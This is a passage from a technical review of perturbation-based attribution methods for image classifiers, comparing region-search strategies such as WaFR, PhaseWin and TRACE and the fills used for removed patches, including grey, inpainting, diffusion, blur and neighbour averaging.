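The largest test used whole microscope slides of lymph nodes, with sides of 26,880 to 110,848 pixels and up to 5.5 billion pixels per slide. The classifier divides a slide into patches of 224 by 224 pixels and combines their features into one prediction, so the smallest square in the search was one such patch. WaFR needed a median of 176 runs (range 166 to 902).

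Danese and colleagues scored the maps by AUROC, here the probability that a random tumour patch scores higher than a random patch of its surroundings. Guessing would give 0.5. WaFR averaged 0.949, h-Shap 0.922 and the fixed grid 0.625. The difference between WaFR and h-Shap was not statistically significant, but on a slide where they timed both, WaFR took 458 runs and h-Shap took 27,968.

The fixed grid scored low mostly because it was coarse. On the timed slide it used only 50 runs, so each square was thousands of pixels wide. Squares 224 pixels wide would need at least 14,401 runs on a square slide 26,880 pixels wide. The comparison therefore shows how a fixed grid performs with few runs, but doesn't show how well it would work at the same level of detail.

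The search also contributed little to the AUROC of 0.949. When Danese and colleagues turned it off and used only random masks, with at least as many runs, the AUROC fell by only 0.009. The search mattered more for finding the single best patch. With the search, the highest-scoring patch was at least half tumour on every slide tested, compared with 60% of slides without it. Grad-CAM, which needs access to the inside of the network, located the tumours better than WaFR.

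Coarse-to-fine search can still take many model runs on such slides. With no limit on runs, HiPe needed a median of 54,726 on the 16 slides it finished, and it had not finished four others after 870,000. Its rule for choosing which squares to split evidently selected far more of them.

### When a large square hides the evidence

WaFR's search relies on the assumption that a large square contains nothing important if removing it has little effect. Danese and colleagues point out that redundant evidence, or regions that interact across the image, can make this assumption false. In the photograph with two dogs, either dog is enough for the label, so removing a square that covers only one has little effect and the search would never split that square. The random masks can still reveal both dogs, but only at the resolution of the 16 by 16 grid, where each cell is 512 pixels wide on an image 8,192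 pixels wide.

Evidence for and against the label can also cancel inside a large square. Selecting squares by the size of the change in either direction does not help, because there is no change to detect. Starting with smaller squares would help, but it requires more computation.

Because the threshold is relative, the square with the largest change always passes unless every change is exactly zero. In a real network, removing one of the two dogs would shift the logit slightly, and so would removing a patch of grass. The search could then follow these small shifts down to the smallest squares and rank the pixels it finds there above everything that the regression identified. Requiring a minimum change in the logit before splitting a square would prevent this, but the user would have to choose that minimum.

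### Searching for the best set of regions

All these searches decide region by region whether to look closer. Another group of methods looks for a small set of regions that together account for the prediction. They score a set $S$ by how well it supports the label alone and how much the output drops without it:

$$F(S) = u(S) + u(D) - u(D\setminus S).$$

*Greedy selection* starts with an empty set, tries adding each region, keeps the one that raises $F$ the most, and repeats. In the two-dog photograph, the first dog raises $F$ from 0 to 1, because that dog alone is enough to produce the label. The second dog raises $F$ to 2, because removing both dogs destroys the prediction. Greedy selection therefore ranks both dogs above the grass.

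Ranking $n$ regions requires trying $n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = n(n+1)/2$ sets, with two runs for each, or 4,160 runs for 64 regions. If the regions kept a fixed size as the image grew, the number of runs would grow with the fourth power of the image's side length. An image 8,192 pixels wide has 262,144 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and ranking them would require trying 34 billion sets.

Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value for a set of the same size if the objective meets two conditions. Adding a region must never lower the objective, and returns must diminish, meaning that a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this guarantee does not apply to $F$ unless the effects of the regions add up. Because $F(S) + F(D\setminus S)$ always equals $2u(D)$, a region adds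 exactly as much when it joins last as when it joins first. With diminishing returns, its contribution could never grow in between, so it would have to stay the same throughout.

Greedy selection can go wrong if we change the example slightly. Suppose the classifier produces the label only when both the head and the body of a dog are visible, and either complete dog is enough. Then no single region changes $F$, because one head or body alone does not produce the label, and removing it leaves the other dog complete. The first choice is therefore arbitrary, and greedy selection may add several patches of grass before it picks part of a dog.

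PhaseWin uses fewer model runs than greedy selection by testing fewer regions at each step. It tests all the remaining regions once, accepts the best, and sorts the others by how much they would add. It discards the weakest, sets aside those in the middle, and continues with the strongest, retesting only those in a small window. When the gains become too small, it starts again with a full scan. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of regions if the number of full scans stays fixed. Gu and colleagues prove this for images whose regions fall into a fixed number of groups, where the first region chosen from a group contributes most of the group's total gain.

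The PhaseWin experiments used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 50 superpixels. The model was CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained to match images with text.

| Method | Model runs | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 1,736 | 0.824 | 0.139 |
| PhaseWin | 872 | 0.799 | 0.163 |
| HSIC | 1,536 | 0.676 | 0.262 |
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.636 | 0.316 |

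PhaseWin halved the number of runs and scored only slightly worse on both tests. The large lead of greedy selection and PhaseWin over HSIC and RISE calls for more caution, because both methods optimise almost exactly what the insertion and deletion tests measure. They choose each region using the model's outputs for the chosen regions alone and for the image with those regions removed.

### Testing whole sets at once

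Choosing regions one at a time can miss a set whose members only matter together. In July 2026, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, introduced TRACE, which tests complete sets of a fixed size. They divide an image into 64 superpixels. There are 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 of these, so TRACE samples:

1. Give every region the same weight.
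2. Draw a batch of masks that each keep exactly $k$ regions, favouring regions with higher weights.
3. Run the model on each mask and select the masks with the highest outputs.
4. Raise the weights of the regions that appear often in the selected masks, and lower the others.
5. Repeat for a few rounds and return the best mask seen.

In the photograph where the classifier needs a whole dog, suppose each head and each body is one of the 64 regions. A random set of 8 regions then contains a complete dog about 2.8% of the time. Even if the weights never changed, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of 160 masks included such a set.

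Larger combinations are harder to find by chance. Gu and colleagues estimate how much the changing weights help, using five rounds of 32 masks. If 0.5% of the initial masks reach at least 80% of the best possible output, random sampling would have a 55% chance of finding one. If each round also made drawing such a mask 50% more likely than in the round before, a rate they assume rather than measure, the chance would be 88%.

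One experiment tested TRACE on two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. For each question that a model had answered wrongly, the goal was to find one mask that would make it answer correctly. TRACE succeeded in 255 of 270 cases (94%) with Qwen and 288 of 300 (96%) with LLaVA. The better of two gradient-based methods succeeded in 73% of cases with Qwen and 70% with LLaVA, even though it could try a series of masks for each question.

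The search requires the correct answer, because it looks for masks that make that answer more likely. A high success rate therefore shows that such masks exist and that TRACE can find them. It is weaker evidence that the hidden regions caused the mistake, since hiding most of a picture may be enough to turn a "yes" into a "no". Testing random masks with the same number of regions would show how often that happens.

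Greedy selection can also start from TRACE's mask. It first ranks the regions in the mask, keeps the leading ones, and then ranks the rest of the image. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions, this raised the insertion score from 0.931 to 0.935 for Qwen and from 0.915 to 0.917 for LLaVA. The number of runs fell slightly, from about 4,150 to 3,980 and from about 4,250 to 4,100, respectively. PhaseWin alone scored 0.925 with 2,240 runs for Qwen and 0.909 with 1,540 runs for LLaVA, so the extra runs in greedy selection improved the score only slightly here.

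The gain was larger on ImageNet photographs with CLIP ViT-L/14, where the insertion score rose from 0.843 to 0.868. With CLIP RN101, a convolutional network, TRACE raised the score from 0.668 to 0.685, while CoPAIR, another starting method from the same paper, raised it to 0.704. CoPAIR merges neighbouring superpixels into larger groups, tests the groups individually and in pairs, and passes the best regions to greedy selection. Starting with large regions can therefore help even when the final ranking uses small ones.

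Users of TRACE have to choose $k$ in advance, and two searches of the same image can return different masks. Like Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, TRACE may keep either of the two dogs, and the mask does not show that keeping the other would have worked equally well.

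## What is put in place of a removed patch

Removing a square hides its contents better than removing scattered pixels does, because the surviving pixels are farther away. But something has to fill the square, and a filled square is itself a visible shape with straight edges. If a program blacks out a random half of the 196 patches in a photograph, the borders between black and visible patches total about 2,900 pixels in length, and they all lie on a grid of lines 16 pixels apart.

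### What black patches do to a classifier

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term *missingness bias* for errors that occur when a model reacts to the filled-in region instead of to the absence of what was there. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed the patches in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient. For a ResNet-50, they painted the removed patches black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they left out the patches' tokens, which requires no fill.

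When a random half of each photograph was blacked out, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's stayed spread across the classes. The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, so the loss of evidence is unlikely to be the main cause of the changes.

Some changes of label are reasonable, such as from one breed of dog to another. Jain and colleagues therefore measured how closely the old and new labels were related in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones, while the transformer's were still related.

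Results were similar with other solid colours, random noise and other convolutional networks. Superpixels did not solve the problem either. The bias appeared with every patch size from 14 to 56 pixels, though it was weaker for very large patches, probably because they form fewer edges and a less regular pattern.

Yeh and colleagues removed squares far smaller than a quarter of the image from ImageNet photographs, so the shift towards "crossword puzzle" is most relevant to methods that remove many regions at once, such as LIME. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. The maps agreed only slightly more than random maps would.

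They also removed the top-ranked patches to see how soon the ResNet changed its answer. LIME's map for that network did no better than a random map or maps made for other networks. The transformer changed its answer soonest when the patches were ranked by its own map. Its maps agreed perfectly across fill colours, but only because dropping tokens involves no colour, so this agreement doesn't show that the maps are accurate.

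### Retraining and dropping tokens

Retraining the ResNet with a random half of the patches blacked out greatly reduced the bias, and LIME's map for the retrained network did better than a random map. But, as in Hooker and colleagues' test, the retrained network differs from the one that needs explaining.

Dropping tokens avoids that problem. Each token includes its patch's position, and the transformer's later layers accept any number of tokens, so a program can delete some without changing the rest. When Jain and colleagues retrained the transformer with half its tokens missing, its behaviour hardly changed, so the original model could already handle missing tokens.

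Part of this advantage comes from the architecture, since even blacking out patches caused much less bias in the transformer than in the ResNet. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further, but it requires access to the model's internals, and it removes exactly the intended region only when that region lines up with the patch grid. Otherwise, Jain and colleagues dropped every token that the region touched, which for a 16-pixel square overlapping four patches removes four times the intended area.

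### Correcting the output

The main recent follow-up leaves both the fill and the network alone. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by how much removal changes the share of images assigned to each class. If $p_c$ is the share assigned to class $c$ before removal and $q_c$ the share afterwards, the bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

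With two classes that start at 50% each, a shift to 78% and 22% gives a bias of about 0.17.

Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, corrects the model's logits $z$ with a linear formula, $Wz+b$. It chooses the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected answers on altered images match the model's answers on the originals as closely as possible. This fitting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. They recommend a separate correction for each share of the image removed, because the bias grows with that share.

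MCal was tested on a vision transformer and three medical image datasets. On one of them, the bias was 0.170 with black patches, 0.150 when the transformer ignored the missing patches' tokens, 0.097 with mean-coloured patches, and 0.009 with MCal. Retraining did best on brain scans, with a bias of 0.0007. The small gain from ignoring tokens suggests Jain and colleagues' result may not hold for every transformer and dataset.

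A low bias can be misleading, since a model would have zero bias if it mistook tumours for healthy tissue and healthy tissue for tumours in equal numbers. However, MCal also improved accuracy on altered images, and LIME and SHAP maps of the brain scans became better at showing regions that could support the prediction on their own.

MCal may help less with maps made from single squares of equal size. Adding $b$ shifts the logit by the same amount for every square, so only $W$ can change which square causes the largest drop in the logit. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, $W$ and $b$ contain about a million parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that so many can overfit. They suggest either penalising large values or rescaling each logit separately.

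### Sampling the patch from its surroundings

Another approach is to make the fill less conspicuous. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replaced each patch with random content that was likely given its surroundings. They used patches 10 pixels wide and predicted the contents of each from the rest of a 14-pixel-wide patch around it. For each position, they drew 10 versions from a normal distribution, ran the classifier on each, and averaged the probabilities. The score was the resulting change in the log-odds of the label.

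With this fill, a pixel gets a high score only if it affects the classifier's output and is hard to predict from its neighbours. For a linear model, the average drop in output equals the pixel's weight times the difference between its actual value and the value predicted from its neighbours. A pixel that can be predicted perfectly therefore scores zero, however large its weight.

Zintgraf and colleagues consider it an advantage that predictable pixels get low scores, because such pixels are redundant. When they instead took replacement patches from other photographs, the maps gave too much importance to predictable parts of a saxophone. Low scores for those parts are right if the map should show where the image holds information that can't be found nearby, but misleading if it should show which pixels the classifier uses.

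The method took 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG. According to Seo and colleagues, the 70 minutes were for a 256 by 256 image with 10 samples at every pixel position, or about 655,000 model runs. Moving the patch five pixels at a time would have cut the 70 minutes to about three.

Seo and colleagues filled their superpixels with colours sampled from the edges of the photograph, which usually show the background. Removing a Samoyed dog this way lowered the predicted probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%, while removing another dog or the grass had little effect. Their method took about 5 seconds per image, mostly because it needed only 62 altered copies. The fill would work less well if the object reached the edge of the photograph or the background had a strong texture.

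### Generative inpainting

An *inpainter* is a generative model that fills a hole with plausible content. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) replaced the grey fill with an inpainter called DeepFill-v1 in several methods, including the sliding square. They moved a 29-pixel square three pixels at a time and changed only the fill, so the comparison isolates its effect.

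| Deletion score (lower is better) | Grey square | Inpainted square | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.208 |
| Places365, photographs of scenes | 0.256 | 0.194 | 0.215 |

On Places365, the map from the grey square did worse than a random map. The deletion test set pixels to zero, the same fill as the grey square, so if anything it should have favoured that map. Inpainting reduced the sliding-square map's error in locating objects from 41.9% to 39.0%, but marking the whole photograph as the object gives about the same error, so the map is still not a good guide to the object's position.

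Agarwal and Nguyen suggest that the improvement comes from squares that miss the object. Replacing a 53-pixel square outside the object's bounding box changed the probability by an average of 0.09 with grey and 0.04 with inpainting. Some of the extra change with grey is probably missingness bias, but some may be a real effect of losing the background, which the inpainter partly restores.

The inpainted maps also depended less on the size of the square by two of three similarity measures, and about as much by the third. When Agarwal and Nguyen tried LIME, the classifier gave about 20% of the images with grey superpixels one of just three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). With inpainting, the labels were spread almost evenly.

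An inpainter can also restore the removed evidence. In one photograph, a grey square over part of a freight car lowered the classifier's probability for the car from 0.832 to 0.391. When an inpainter filled the square instead, it redrew the missing part of the car, so the probability fell less.

A better inpainter would have the same problem. If the visible part of the car is enough to show that it is a freight car, every realistic way to fill the hole still shows a freight car, and the score of any classifier that recognises one barely drops. Whenever the surroundings determine what belongs in the hole, a fill can remove that evidence only by creating a picture that would almost never occur. Yeh and colleagues removed squares to avoid this redundancy between the removed pixels and their surroundings, but an inpainter brings it back for any square smaller than the object.

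Inpainting fails in a different way when the hole is very large. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid the background and kept only a bird, DeepFill-v1 filled the background with feathers and beaks. Inpainting is therefore better suited to removing one square than to hiding most of the image.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) also object, in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, that inpainting replaces features instead of removing them, and that a picture can look plausible to people but still be unlike the training data. They keep the simple fill and multiply each output by a score for how normal the altered image appears, from 0 for a completely grey image to 1 for the original. The score depends on how closely the image's features match the nearest class. Removing real evidence could also weaken that match, so the score may not distinguish an unnatural image from one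 that has only lost evidence.

### Diffusion models as fills

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, produce more realistic fills. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model called Stable Diffusion to explain a network that finds harbour seals in drone photographs. They replaced whole seals with ice or water in 44 photographs, and the network found no seals in 36 of them. When they put the original seals from each photograph on 15 new backgrounds, the network no longer found the seals in only 6.4% of the 660 resulting pictures. These results suggest that the network relies mainly on the seals.

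Replacing seals with boats was less reliable. Only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a convincing boat, and the network still detected seals in 10 of those 20. For two similar-looking replacements, the network detected no seal in one but detected a seal with a confidence of 0.45 in the other. A single generated fill is therefore weak evidence, and averaging over several would be safer.

That would add to an already long computing time. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite five days for 50,000 images on one A100 graphics processor, or 8.6 seconds per image. At that speed, filling each of the 196 patches in a photograph once would take 28 minutes, and filling the 20,000 squares that Yeh and colleagues used would take two days. Faster generators would shorten this, but running the classifier takes only a tiny fraction of that time.

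Limiting what a generator learns to draw can stop it from restoring the evidence. *IBO* (2024) trains a diffusion model only on tissue without cancer, then uses it to fill cancerous regions when testing explanations. Such a model should have little tendency to redraw a tumour, even if the surrounding tissue suggests one. This works only when the user already knows what evidence to remove. For an unexplained photograph, the user would have to guess that evidence before choosing what the generator may draw.

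The choice of generator can also affect the result. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects with Nano Banana 2, a diffusion-based image editor, to compare which objects matter to people's and models' descriptions of a scene. Such editors can change parts of the picture outside the hole. The study repeated all the removals with an older type of generator, and the gap between people and models remained statistically significant. This supports the overall finding, but the map for a single photograph could still change with the generator.

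### Blurred and low-detail fills

Blurring is a compromise that takes less computation. Jain and colleagues found that it reduced missingness bias in the ResNet but didn't remove it. They could still roughly tell what a photograph showed after blurring all of it. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 whole photographs, and enough evidence remained for their classifier to give the correct label an average probability of 0.32.

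WaFR, the coarse-to-fine search by Danese and colleagues, uses a similar fill. It divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid and replaces each removed pixel with the mean colour of its cell. On photographs of manufactured objects, switching from constant grey to this fill raised the share of positive attribution inside the marked defects from 0.575 to 0.668. It also cut the average search from 143 model runs to 98, presumably because fewer harmless squares changed the output enough for the search to split them.

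Filling each cell with its mean colour works well for defects such as scratches, which are much smaller than a cell and almost disappear in the average. Evidence that spans several cells remains visible as a coarse mosaic. A large brown dog on grass would still be a brown shape on green, so a classifier that relied on colour and outline might barely respond to the fill.

Agarwal and Nguyen tested how much evidence some of these fills leave, using 1,000 photographs of birds. They replaced the whole bird and measured how often another classifier, Inception-v3, still named it correctly. Inception-v3 was right for 92.3% of the unaltered photographs.

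| Fill | Birds still recognised | How natural the image looks | What can distort the score drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 4.4% | Unnatural | Strong artificial texture |
| Inpainting | 8.9% | Usually natural | The generator may restore the evidence or add new objects |
| Grey | 13.3% | Unnatural | Edges, and the outline of the removed object |
| Blur | 26.4% | Fairly natural | Colours and broad shapes remain |
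| Mean colour of each grid cell | Not tested | In between | Large objects remain as a mosaic |
| Sampling from the surroundings | Not tested | Fairly natural for small patches | Predictable evidence returns |
| Dropping tokens | Not tested | No fill to see | The model may not be used to missing patches |

A fill can produce a low recognition rate and still be a poor choice. Noise removes the most evidence in this test, but the noise itself could also lower the score. Inpainting does almost as well here because the hole covers the entire bird, leaving the generator little to copy. If the hole were a small square on the bird's wing, the generator would probably fill it with more wing.

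### When the shape of the mask reveals the class

Retraining a network on altered images adapts it to the fill, but the network can also learn to classify images using the mask itself. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which a classifier is trained to identify whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution map marks the object, and the test removes it. If the hole is visible, a retrained network can still answer correctly based on which side the hole is on. Its accuracy stays high, which wrongly suggests that the map missed the important pixels.

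Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask, and $x'$ the filled image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information that the pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information that the mask adds once the filled image is known.

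In the left-or-right example, both classes are equally common and the remaining pixels carry no information about the class. The first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit. With a grey fill, anyone can read the mask from the image, so the third term is 0 and the whole bit leaks. With an undetectable fill, the third term is 1 bit and nothing leaks.

A mask produced by an attribution method can itself reveal an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only masks of the pixels that attribution methods had ranked highest, without any of the image's colours. It reached nearly 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. This weakens comparisons of attribution methods that rely on retraining tests, such as the one by Hooker and colleagues. It doesn't affect their result for random removal, because a random mask contains no information about the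 class.

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 each and the diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all of them together. They then add a little noise so that a network can't easily detect the averaging.

They ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. The fill also made retraining largely unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the other. Skipping retraining cut the time to test one attribution method from 65 minutes to about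 half a minute.

Squares do not prevent this leak, because a square on the left reveals the object's position as clearly as any other shape. They do hide the object's outline better than superpixels do. Rong and colleagues' fill may also work less well for large squares than for the individual pixels they removed. Inside a large square, the fill is a smooth blend of the colours along the border, which a network could probably learn to spot in a textured photograph.
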